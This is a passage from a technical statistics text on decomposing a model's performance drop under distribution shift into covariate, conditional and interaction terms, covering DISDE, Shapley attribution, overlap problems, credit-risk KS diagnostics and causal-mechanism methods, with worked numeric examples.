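The standard error of an ordinary average shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so four times the data halves it. Flexible classifiers usually improve more slowly. If a classifier's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), halving it takes sixteen times the data. Cai and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, the errors in the three estimated terms still shrink like 1/√n even when the classifier used to estimate them improves more slowly. Under the same conditions, these errors follow a normal distribution in large samples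 (asymptotic normality), so standard errors and confidence intervals can be calculated in the usual way.

The proof covers a domain classifier that uses kernel smoothing, which estimates π(x) as the share of target cases among the cases near x, with closer cases counting more. The bandwidth, σ, determines how far away a case can be and still count. A wider bandwidth averages over more cases, which reduces noise but blurs real differences between neighboring feature values. DISDE averages over the whole sample, so the noise at different feature values mostly cancels, but the blurring tends to push the estimate in one direction. The best bandwidth for DISDE is therefore narrower than the one that would make the classifier most accurate, a choice known as undersmoothing.

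For a bandwidth of σ = n^b, the condition in the theorem works out to

−1/(2d + 4p) < b < −1/(2k)

Here d is the number of features, p is the number of derivatives that the proof requires of the kernel and of the densities, and k is the order of the kernel. Higher orders remove more of the blurring. No b satisfies the condition unless k is greater than d + 2p, so each additional feature makes the requirement harder to meet, and a census dataset has dozens of features. The employment experiments used random forests, which average many decision trees, rather than kernel smoothing. Cai and colleagues point to related results for other kinds of classifiers and recommend mild undersmoothing in general, but they know of no reliable way to choose the amount of undersmoothing automatically.

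The theorem also assumes that π(x) is bounded away from 0 and 1 for almost every x. That rules out a group like c, which occurs only in the target, so π(c) = 1. The decomposition is still meaningful in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its confidence intervals, even though one purpose of the method is to find losses on unseen cases.

DISDE is a plug-in estimator, which puts the classifier's output into a formula as if it were the truth. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) warn that plug-in estimators generally don't reach the 1/√n rate when the machine-learning model inside them converges more slowly, and that analysts then can't use them to construct confidence intervals. DISDE avoids this problem through undersmoothing, so its intervals are only as trustworthy as that choice. For their own decomposition,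 Feng and colleagues instead derive debiased estimators, which correct for the leading effect of the error in the fitted models.

When its conditions hold, DISDE is also efficient, meaning that without further assumptions about the populations, no other well-behaved estimator has lower variance in large samples. Cai and colleagues support this with a shortcut that treats the features as discrete, not a fully rigorous derivation of the lower bound.

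In practice, there are three ways to get a standard error. The first uses a formula from the proof, which adds up the uncertainty from the losses, from α and from the classifier. Another is the half-sample bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws half of the cases, recomputes the terms and observes how much they vary. The theorem justifies this procedure. The ordinary bootstrap draws a sample of the original size with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. Cai and colleagues only conjecture that it is valid here, but they recommend it for routine use because it is simple and gave similar results. For the model trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland, which they had deliberately trained without data on education, they report these figures in percentage points of accuracy:

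| Term | Estimate | Standard error, ordinary bootstrap | Standard error, half-sample bootstrap | Standard error, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-to-shared | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Conditional | 6.29 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Shared-to-target | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The conditional term is more than five standard errors from zero with either method. The source-to-shared term could easily be zero. The shared-to-target term is 2.0 standard errors from zero with the ordinary bootstrap and 1.6 with the formula, so the choice of method could change whether an analyst calls it significant. Across the nine terms in the three employment experiments, the ordinary bootstrap gave a smaller standard error than the half-sample bootstrap in seven, though never by more than 0.2 points. Cai and colleagues refitted the employment model on every resample in these experiments, so the standard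 errors include uncertainty from training as well as from the choice of test cases.

### Errors in the domain classifier

Standard errors don't show whether the domain classifier is systematically wrong. The total doesn't show this either, because the three estimates sum to the observed drop whatever weights we use, so a bad classifier only changes how the drop is divided among them.

Two faulty classifiers for the 1,250 cases above illustrate this. One is uninformative and gives every case the overall probability of 0.2, while the other is overconfident and exaggerates the difference between the groups.

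| Domain classifier | π(a) | π(b) | Source-to-shared | Conditional | Shared-to-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.111 | 0.429 | 0.032 | 0.136 | 0.072 |
| Uninformative | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| Overconfident | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.093 |

An uninformative classifier gives every case in a sample the same weight, so reweighting leaves each sample's mix of cases unchanged. The comparison between the reweighted samples then includes the whole difference in mix, and the analyst counts the entire drop as conditional shift. A classifier that misses only part of the difference between the populations causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the cases it fails to recognize as typical of the target are also the harder ones, the analyst will overestimate conditional shift.

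The overconfident classifier errs in the other direction here. It gives too much weight to the source cases in group b, which make up 43% of the reweighted source, and too little to the target cases in group b, which make up only 29% of the reweighted target. The conditional term then compares the source's risks on a harder mix with the target's risks on an easier one, and its share of the drop falls from 57% to 42%. Errors of seven percentage points in π(b) and three in π(a) were enough to change which kind of shift appears to account for most of the drop.

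Cai and colleagues recommend several checks. The simplest is whether the average of π(x) over the pooled data is close to α, but for both faulty classifiers it equals α exactly. A calibration check compares predicted with observed frequencies. For example, half of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.5 should come from the target. Li and colleagues suggest making this comparison within each tenth of the score distribution and adjusting the scores where the frequencies differ. That would expose the overconfident classifier, since only 43% of the cases in group b come from the target. The uninformative classifier would still pass, because 20% of all cases come from the target. A balance check compares the mix of features in the two samples after weighting, and it exposes both faults. With many features, though, an analyst usually compares averages one feature at a time, and samples that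 match on each feature may still differ in how the features combine.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, found a similar asymmetry for a different measure of conditional shift. The method trains one domain classifier on the features alone and another on the features and the outcome. If knowing the outcome improves the prediction of which population a case came from, the outcome must relate differently to the features in the two populations. Oda proved that a poor features-only classifier can inflate this measure by at most the amount by which its prediction loss exceeds the best possible loss. In a constructed example where only the mix of features differed, a features-only classifier of the wrong form falsely indicated conditional shift, and using a more flexible classifier removed the error. The bound doesn't carry over to DISDE because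 the measure concerns distributions rather than a model's losses, but improving the features-only classifier is a remedy there too.

When the shift is strong, a domain classifier that is well calibrated on average can still give inaccurate weights. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) simulated shifts in Dry Bean, a dataset of bean measurements, so that the true weights were known. After recalibration, the classifier's average calibration error was 0.041 under a moderate shift toward harder beans and 0.039 under a shift twice as strong, but the mean squared error of the weights rose from 2.27 to 20.14.

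Weights that fully turn the source's mix into the target's are especially sensitive to classifier error, because with equal sample sizes they equal π/(1 − π). If the true π is 0.95 and the classifier gives 0.99, that weight jumps from 19 to 99. Under DISDE, the weight of a source case rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The weight of a target case falls from 0.05 to 0.01, which is a large relative error, but the case contributes little at either weight.

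### Poor overlap

If the domain classifier is almost always right on held-out cases, and highly confident, the two populations may have few feature values in common. Bounded weights don't solve this problem. Suppose group a makes up 98% of the source and 2% of the target, group b makes up the rest, and we have 1,000 cases from each population. The shared distribution is half a and half b, so the 20 source cases in group b carry as much total weight as the 980 in group a. The effective sample size, using the standard approximation (Σw)²/Σw², is 78, which means the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 78 cases.

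Li and colleagues give a related formula for the cost of weighting, which needs no outcomes and so can be computed before looking at any losses:

variance inflation = (1/n_P + 1/n_Q)^(−1) × [Σw_P² / (Σw_P)² + Σw_Q² / (Σw_Q)²]

In the sample of 1,000 source and 250 target cases, weighting multiplies the variance of the conditional term by 1.22, which widens its confidence interval by about 11%. With the 98% and 2% shares, weighting multiplies the variance by 12.8, which makes the interval more than three times as wide.

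Poor overlap also limits which people the conditional term describes. The relationship between features and outcome may have changed a great deal among people who are common in Maryland and rare in West Virginia, but almost none of that change would enter the conditional term. A small conditional term is therefore weak evidence of a stable relationship when the populations are easy to tell apart. Oda states this as an inequality for the two-classifier measure. Knowing which of two equally likely populations a case came from provides ln 2 nats of information. If the features supply most of it, the outcome can add little, however much the relationship has changed. Oda then recommends deferring judgment instead of concluding that nothing changed.

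The choice of features determines how much the two samples overlap. A column that records the state would let the classifier separate West Virginia from Maryland perfectly, so Cai and colleagues advise leaving such identifiers out. Less obvious features can act as partial identifiers, and a more flexible classifier can find combinations of features that separate the samples. No statistical test determines how complex the classifier should be. Li and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which a simple model may leave the groups unbalanced, while each increase in complexity pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 and removes usable cases from the comparison.

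### Decomposing by something other than the features

Nothing in the derivation requires the conditioning variable to be the model's full set of features. Cai and colleagues replace X with any variable Z that can be computed from a case's features and outcome, and define the conditional risk as

R_P(z) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Z = z]

and likewise R_Q(z). The domain classifier then predicts the population from Z, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The covariate terms become the effect of a change in the distribution of Z. The conditional term becomes the effect of a change in everything else about a case given Z, including the features that Z leaves out.

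If Z is a subset of the features, such as age alone, the conditional term also includes changes in schooling or marital status among people of the same age. Leaving out features therefore either has no effect or moves covariate shift into the conditional term. If Z is a constant, the conditional term equals the whole drop. The uninformative domain classifier gave the same result for the same reason.

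Z can also be a learned representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before making its prediction. A domain classifier can handle this list far more easily than the raw image. The model's prediction depends only on the representation, so a large conditional term means that the same representation goes with different outcomes in the two populations. The network may then have learned features that don't suit both. Z can be metadata too, such as a patient's ward, which a hospital may record but not give to the model. Decomposing by ward would show how much of the drop comes from a change in the share of patients in each ward.

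When Z is the outcome itself, DISDE measures label shift. Suppose the model in the two-group example predicts that everyone in group a has a job and nobody in group b does. It is then wrong about the jobless people in group a and the employed people in group b.

| | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Share of the target | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Share of the shared distribution | 0.71 | 0.29 |
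| Error rate on the source | 0.077 | 0.364 |
| Error rate on the target | 0.484 | 0.211 |

The source-to-shared term is now 0.019, the conditional term 0.246 and the shared-to-target term −0.025. The fall in employment from 78% to 62% has almost no net effect on the error rate, because jobless people have a higher error rate than employed people in the source but a lower one in the target. The conditional term, which here measures the change in the features of people with a given employment status, slightly exceeds the total drop of 0.24. Much of that change comes from group b growing from 8% of employed people in the source to 48% in the target. This growth counted as covariate shift when we conditioned on the group.

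## How order, factorization and overlap change the answer

We have now divided the two-group example's drop of 0.24 in several ways, and the conditional term has ranged from 0.136 under DISDE to 0.246 when we conditioned on employment status. All of these figures are calculated correctly, and they differ because of the intermediate step. The data determine the loss on the source and the loss on the target, but each method divides the difference between them by using the loss on a different hypothetical population.

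### The order of the two changes

With two mixes of cases and two sets of risks, the example has four possible error rates:

| | Source mix | Target mix |
|---|---|---|
| Source risks | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Target risks | 0.26 | 0.38 |

If we change the features first, the risk rises from 0.14 to 0.22 and then to 0.38, so the covariate term is 0.08 and the conditional term is 0.16. If we change the conditional risks first, it rises from 0.14 to 0.26 and then to 0.38, so both terms are 0.12. Conditional shift therefore accounts for two thirds of the increase in the first order and half in the second. Labor economists face the same choice when they pick a reference group to decompose a wage gap.

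The two orders disagree by 0.04, which is the interaction:

E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] − E_P[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] = 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04

The interaction is positive because the error rate rose more in group b (by 0.2) than in group a (by 0.1), and group b is more common in the target than in the source. The interaction would be zero if the error rate had risen equally in both groups, and negative if it had risen more in group a. Changing the feature distribution first adds the interaction to the conditional term, and changing the error rates first adds it to the covariate term.

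Singh et al. and Feng et al. both change the features first. Feng et al. use three steps, changing baseline features such as demographics, then other features such as diagnosis codes, then the outcome. Putting the outcome last lets a lender estimate the covariate term before it knows which new borrowers will default, because the middle quantity, E_Q[R_P(X)], requires outcomes only from the source. The conditional term is then an average over the target, which is the population the model now serves. In the opposite order, the conditional term measures how much the new relationship between features and outcome would have changed the model's average loss in the source population.

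Sometimes we can take the order from history, for example if a hospital admitted a new kind of patient in spring and changed its treatment in autumn. But when we move a model from West Virginia to Maryland, neither change came first.

### Separating the interaction or averaging it

One way to avoid choosing an order is to report the interaction as a third term, as in the three-part wage decomposition. The example then has a covariate term of 0.08, a conditional term of 0.12 and an interaction of 0.04. *A general decomposition formula with interaction effects* (Biewen, 2014) extends this approach to any number of factors. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) defends the separate interaction term with an analogy to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it would be arbitrary to assign the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added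 last.

Naszodi also shows that the choice of method can reverse a finding. The study uses census data from five countries to examine the share of couples whose partners have the same level of education. That share depends on how much people want a partner like themselves and on how many men and women have each level of education. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences alone was negative, but adding the interaction made it positive. In the American and Portuguese data, the choice of method made little difference.

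The other way is to average over the orders with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It gives each factor its average contribution over all possible orders. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general framework on it, and Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it to economists whose results depend on order. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply it to performance drops. Two factors have only two orders, so each term receives half of the interaction. In the two-group example, this gives the same 0.10 and 0.14 as Kitagawa's formula.

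Zhang and colleagues prove that, with exact weights, the terms from this average sum to the drop, and a distribution gets a term of zero if it did not change or if its change never affects the loss. Under the same assumption, swapping the source and the target reverses the sign of every term. A fixed order lacks this sign-reversal property. For example, changing the features first gives a covariate term of 0.08 from source to target, but −0.12 from target to source. DISDE has the property because its shared distribution is symmetric in the two populations.

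The average hides how much of each term is interaction. Zhang and colleagues derive both terms for a case with a single feature. The model predicts Y as φ times X, and the loss is the squared error. In reality, Y equals a slope times X plus noise. Between source and target, the slope changes from θ₁ to θ₂ and the mean of X changes from μ₁ to μ₂, while the variance of X stays at σ². The Shapley terms are

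Covariate term: ½(μ₂² − μ₁²) [(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

Conditional term: [σ² + ½(μ₁² + μ₂²)] [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²]

Suppose that the slope rises from 1 to 2, the mean of X rises from 0 to 2, σ² is 1, and the model learned the source slope exactly, so φ = 1. The expected loss rises by 5, of which the Shapley formulas assign 2 to covariate shift and 3 to conditional shift. A change in X alone would not raise the loss, because the model has the right slope for every x. A change in the slope alone would raise it by 1, and the remaining 4 is interaction. Restoring the old distribution of X would remove 4 of the 5, and restoring the old slope would remove all 5. So neither Shapley term equals the reduction in loss from reversing that shift.

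Zhang and colleagues want the covariate term to depend on the new slope, since the two shifts can compound. Biewen and Naszodi would report the compounding separately. With only two factors, the three-part version is more informative, because a reader can calculate the results for both orders and the Shapley averages from 0.08, 0.12 and 0.04, but can't recover those three numbers from the averages alone, 0.10 and 0.14. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors, so averaging is more attractive when an analyst wants to divide the drop among many variables.

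### A fixed order in credit risk

Organizations may prefer a fixed order because different reviewers will then reach the same result. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* proposes one for banks. The KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) statistic measures how well a credit score separates borrowers who repay from those who default. It is the largest difference, across all possible cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups that score below the cutoff.

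The bank first resamples its data to check that the decline in KS is not just noise. It then reweights the old data to match the current mix of products and sales channels, and reweights them again with a domain classifier to match the borrowers' other features. It treats whatever decline remains as evidence that the model has deteriorated. The bank moves to the next step only if the remaining decline exceeds a threshold, which the simulations set at 20%.

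Because this order puts both changes in the mix before the residual, the residual includes any interaction between them and a change in the borrowers' behavior. The order also puts products and channels before other features, so the framework can attribute the effects of those features to products and channels. For example, if a growing sales channel attracts younger borrowers, the effect of their age counts as a change in business.

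In one simulation, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75% and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, so the change in the mix of borrowers explained the decline. In another, only the score's ability to separate borrowers weakened. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, while the reweighted figure was 75.4%. These results show the method can identify a single cause, but they don't test the effect of order, which matters only when both shifts occur.

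The thresholds can also end an investigation early. In a simulation with several simultaneous changes, the decline was 16.5%, of which 7.1 percentage points remained after adjusting for products and channels. The score had become worse at separating borrowers in both segments that continued from one period to the next, but a bank with a 20% threshold would not have investigated.

### Splitting by the outcome instead of the features

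So far we have divided the joint distribution into P(X) and P(Y|X). Dividing it into P(Y) and P(X|Y) instead can change the answer more than reversing the order does.

As in the pneumonia example, a pure label shift looks like both covariate shift and conditional shift to an analyst who conditions on the features. To see the effect on a performance drop, suppose that a disease rises from 10% of patients to 30%, while a test for it stays positive in 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The share of positive tests rises from 27% to 41%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with a positive test is sick rises from 0.09/0.27 = 0.33 to 0.27/0.41 = 0.66.

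Consider a model that predicts from the test result whether a patient is sick. On the source, the most accurate prediction is that everyone is healthy, because even patients with a positive test are more likely to be healthy than sick. The model's error rate then equals the prevalence of the disease and rises from 0.10 to 0.30. We can divide this drop of 0.20 in four ways:

| Conditioning variable and order | Change in the mix | Conditional term |
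|---|---|---|
| Test result, mix first | 0.045 | 0.155 |
| Test result, conditional first | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| Test result, Shapley average | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| Disease status, either order | 0.200 | 0.000 |

Conditional shift accounts for 57% to 78% of the drop if we condition on the test result and for none of it if we condition on the disease.

The imaginary population in the first row helps show which factorization is more sensible. It combines the target's share of positive tests with the source's probability of disease given each result. About 14% of its patients are sick, and the test is positive in 94% of the sick and 32% of the healthy. Those rates were 90% and 20% in both real populations, so the imaginary population could exist only if the test were different. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, require that when banks explain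 a new loss forecast by replacing the old inputs one at a time, every combination of old and new inputs make economic sense. If combinations must likewise make medical sense, conditioning on the test result fails here.

Causal knowledge can guide the choice of factorization. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) defines a change in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, while the process by which the cause produces its effect stays the same. A disease causes its symptoms, so P(X|Y) should be stable when doctors diagnose a disease from symptoms. In prognosis, doctors predict a future event from present characteristics such as age and cholesterol, which may be among its causes, so P(Y|X) should be stable. In both cases, the factorization that starts with the cause confines the change to one factor, the distribution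 of the cause.

You can't tell from the size of a performance drop whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Zhang and colleagues describe two processes, one in which Y causes X and one in which X causes Y. In each, only the mean of the cause changes, and a linear model's loss changes by the same amount. They want their method to attribute the change in loss to Y in the first process and to X in the second, so they require the analyst to supply a causal graph.

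van Amsterdam tested the theory on published models for cardiovascular disease. If P(X|Y) is more stable in diagnosis than in prognosis, then a diagnostic model's AUC should change less at a new site. AUC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so it depends on how the features are distributed within each outcome. The change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, which the theory predicts should be more stable in prognosis.

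Many models don't fit either pattern. A diagnostic model may include age, which can contribute to a disease, and symptoms, which result from it. Reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with prevalence, which should not happen under pure label shift. In other cases, neither variable causes the other. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so a change in how many people smoke alters P(Y|X) and P(X|Y).

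The causal direction can also depend on what the outcome column records. Zhang and colleagues studied models that detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals. They assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at the images. They attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to covariate shift. But if Y meant the tumor itself, the tumor would cause the appearance of the tissue, and the other factorization would be more natural.

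Data with outcomes from both populations can help an analyst choose a factorization. In the disease example, an analyst could see that the test is positive in 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both places, which is a good reason to condition on the disease. Van Amsterdam makes a similar point about validation studies. If a model's discrimination stays stable while its calibration changes, or the reverse, that is better evidence of robustness than if both stay stable, because the populations may hardly have differed if neither changed. But when both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed, the data may not favor either factorization.

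### Where to compare the two risks

Once we condition on the features, every conditional term is an average of R_Q(x) − R_P(x), the change in risk at x, and the remaining choices determine which distribution of x we average over. Changing the features first uses the target distribution, changing the risks first uses the source distribution, and the Shapley average uses an equal mixture of the two. DISDE uses its shared distribution, for which Cai and colleagues also considered two alternatives.

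The first alternative gives each x a share proportional to the smaller of its two densities, min{p(x), q(x)}. In the two-group example, the smaller values are 0.4 for group a and 0.2 for group b, so their shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

| Mix on which we compare the risks | Share of group b | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Minimum of the two densities | 0.33 | 0.133 |
| DISDE's usual shared distribution | 0.36 | 0.136 |
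| Equal mixture (Shapley) | 0.40 | 0.140 |
| Target | 0.60 | 0.160 |

The conditional term must lie between 0.1 and 0.2 for any mix, because those are the changes in risk in the two groups. The choice of mix therefore matters only to the extent that the change in risk differs between groups.

The second alternative is a trimmed mixture, which adds the two densities but drops any x where the smaller density is less than a fraction ε of the larger. The data do not determine ε, but the choice changes the result. In group a the smaller share is half of the larger, and in group b it is a third. With ε = 0.3, both groups stay in and the conditional term is 0.14. With ε = 0.4, group b drops out and the term falls to 0.10. With ε = 0.6, both groups drop out.

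Cai and colleagues repeated their three employment experiments with each definition. Their usual shared distribution and the minimum gave similar results, but the trimmed mixture was sensitive to the threshold, and they advise against it. The agreement between the first two is reassuring, but the experiments were not a demanding test, because they designed each one so that a single kind of shift would dominate. With their usual shared distribution, that shift accounted for at least three quarters of the drop. The choice of distribution could matter more when both shifts are substantial and the change in risk varies widely.

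When each population has cases that the other lacks, only the shared distributions remain available, and the conditional term then describes only the overlap.

The conditional term can leave out much of the target population. In one employment experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Accuracy fell by about 17 points. The conditional term was −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.5, and almost the entire drop was in the shared-to-target term. This shows that the relationship between features and employment was about the same for young people in both samples. The conditional term could not have shown a change among older people, because the source contained no older people. There was no such change here, because the young people were selected from the same population, but an analyst who didn't know that could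 not have ruled out a change from the decomposition alone.

The same limit applies when the conditional term is large. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses DISDE's shared distribution to compare consumer panels simulated by a large language model with real consumers. A large conditional term means that the model's answers differ from those of real people with the same demographics, so reweighting the panel won't remove the difference. This holds only for demographic groups well represented among both the simulated and the real consumers.

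*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* handles missing overlap differently, with a separate term for products or channels that exist in only one period. In one simulation, a segment that made up 40% of the old portfolio disappeared, a new segment made up 30% of the current portfolio, and KS fell from 68.9% to 55.0%. With both segments removed from the comparison, KS fell by only 1.4%. Separate terms show the losses on unfamiliar cases without attributing them to covariate or conditional shift. They work well for a few named products, but with many continuous features it is harder to tell which cases lie outside the overlap.

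### The model and the loss

A conditional term of zero doesn't show that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Suppose that in the two-group example the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in group a and falls from 0.30 to 0.20 in group b. On the target's mix the two changes cancel:

0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0

An analyst who changes the features first would attribute the whole drop, now 0.08, to covariate shift. The conditional term would be 0.10 on the source's mix and 0.06 on DISDE's shared distribution. For this reason, Singh and colleagues examine the subgroups within the average. An expert first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth finding, and their method then tests whether a shift has caused a decline that large in any such subgroup.

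The conditional term also depends on the model. In the case that Zhang and colleagues worked out, suppose again that the true slope rises from 1 to 2 and the mean of X from 0 to 2. Three models with different slopes give these Shapley terms:

| Slope of the model | Covariate term | Conditional term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

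The populations are the same in every row. A model with a slope of 1.5 is equally far from the old slope and the new one, so its conditional term is zero. A model with a slope of 2 has the correct slope for the target but not for the source, so the conditional shift improves its performance.

Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast between two neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. The images in the source were from before 2013, and those in the target were from 2016 or later. One network had standard training. The other, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), had training that rewards learned features whose distribution looks the same in both periods. Here are the resulting terms, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

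| Term | Standard network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Source-to-shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Shared-to-target | 4.62 | 1.49 |

Accuracy fell by about seven points for both networks. Adversarial training reduced the covariate terms as intended, but the same learned features were then associated with different outcomes in the two periods. The comparison varies both the network and the features conditioned on, because Cai and colleagues used each network's own learned features. Still, it would be wrong to call the shift between the two periods itself mostly covariate or mostly conditional.

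Changing the loss can change the split even for the same model. Suppose the model in the original two-group example also reports its confidence, which is 0.9 in group a and 0.7 in group b, matching its accuracy on the source. We now replace the error rate with the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The expected loss rises from 0.09 to 0.17 in group a and from 0.21 to 0.29 in group b. Both increases are 0.08, so the conditional term is 0.08 on any mix, and the covariate term is 0.048. The interaction is now zero, although the populations and predictions are the same. Each additional error adds less to the squared loss when the model is less confident, which offsets the larger rise in group b's error rate.

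Some measures depend on only one part of a factorization. KS compares the scores of good and bad borrowers, so it depends on P(X|Y) and doesn't change under a pure label shift. If we treat the medical test above as a score, its KS is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 in both populations. Reweighting the source to match the target's share of positive tests would lower it to 0.62. An analyst who aligns the features first would therefore report a loss from covariate shift and an equal gain from conditional shift, even though the test performs identically in both populations.

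### Reporting a decomposition

Readers therefore need several details to interpret a statement such as "conditional shift caused 57% of the drop." The analyst should name the model, the loss and the conditioning variables, and explain the choice of factorization. The analyst should also specify the mix of cases used to compare the two risks, and show either the interaction or the result of decomposing in the other order. The report should include the share of each population that has few or no counterparts in the other, and identify which term contains the losses on those cases. If the analyst estimated the weights, the report also needs confidence intervals and the checks on the domain classifier.

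For the two-group example, a short report could be enough: "The model's error rate rose by 0.24. We conditioned on group because we expected the error rate within each group to be more stable than the mix of groups. Both groups occur in both populations, and all shares and rates are exact. Higher error rates within groups account for 0.16 of the increase when weighted by the target's mix and 0.12 when weighted by the source's mix. The change in the mix accounts for the rest."

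## Attributing each part of the drop to single variables

Even a careful split into covariate shift and conditional shift leaves a team with many variables to check. A hospital or census dataset has dozens of features, and a conditional shift may involve only one of them. Several methods divide each term among single variables. They differ in how much the analyst must already know about the causal relationships between variables, and in what a variable's share means.

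To compare them, suppose a model predicts whether people have public health insurance from two features, income (low or high) and residence (urban or rural). In both the source state and the target state, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. In the source, 30% of the people in every combination have public insurance, so the model gives everyone a probability of 30% and predicts that nobody has it. In the target, the share is 50% among people with low incomes and still 30% among the rest, so the error rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Because the mix of features is the same in both states, the whole 0.10 drop in accuracy comes from conditional shift.

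### Attribution to causal mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its causal parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. If the graph is correct and includes every common cause, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

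In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) use this product to explain differences between two distributions. They assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, as when a hospital adopts a new treatment but its patients' ages don't change.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures a change in the whole joint distribution. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities under the new distribution. Each mechanism has its own divergence, and these sum to the total. This sum does not apply to a change in one variable, such as average income. For that, the method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and computes the Shapley value of each.

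Two samples from the same population give slightly different estimates of a mechanism, so an unchanged mechanism could be assigned a nonzero share by chance. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test each mechanism first. They pool the samples, label each row with the sample it came from, and test whether the label is still related to the variable once the variable's parents are known. If they find no relationship, they assign the mechanism a share of zero.

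They applied the method to 30,718 American census records from 1994 to explain why men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. Almost all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education held different occupations. The mechanism for income contributed almost nothing. However, the graph included only two of the 14 recorded attributes other than income, and the result doesn't show why the occupations differed. Labor economists disagree about the reasons for such differences when they decide whether to control for occupation.

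### From changed distributions to changed losses

A mechanism can change considerably without affecting a particular model's loss. In the linear example from the previous section, the Shapley terms for the loss depended on the model's slope, but the KL divergences are the same for every model. If the noise in Y has variance 1, the divergences are 2 for the features and 2.5 for the outcome given the features.

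Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the mechanisms but divide the change in loss. The average over two orders described earlier is the simplest case, with one player for the features and one for the outcome. With a full graph, every variable has its own player, and the calculation has five steps:

1. List the mechanisms in the graph.
2. For each mechanism, train two domain classifiers on the pooled data. One uses the variable and its parents, and the other uses only the parents.
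3. Divide the first classifier's odds that a case comes from the target by the second classifier's odds. The result is the case's weight for that mechanism.
4. For every set of mechanisms, multiply the weights and compute the weighted average loss on held-out source cases. This estimates the loss if only those mechanisms had changed.
5. Average each mechanism's effect over all orders.

The division in step 3 removes any change in the parents and leaves only the change in the variable given its parents. In the earlier two-group example, the error rate in group a rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Each source case that the model gets wrong in group a therefore has a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the outcome mechanism, and each case it gets right has a weight of 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. In group b, the weights are 1.67 and 0.71. The weighted error rate is

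0.8 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.26

which is the error rate we found before for the source's mix and the target's risks.

The weights exist only if every value a variable takes in the target, given its parents, can also occur in the source. The number of sets doubles with each extra mechanism, so analysts have to approximate the Shapley values for large graphs.

In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwest and tested it in the South. They deliberately left many older patients out of the training data, so they knew one reason for the drop in performance in advance. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the shift in the age distribution. When they added older Midwestern patients and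 retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is good evidence for the share attributed to age, but they had no similar check on the other 70%.

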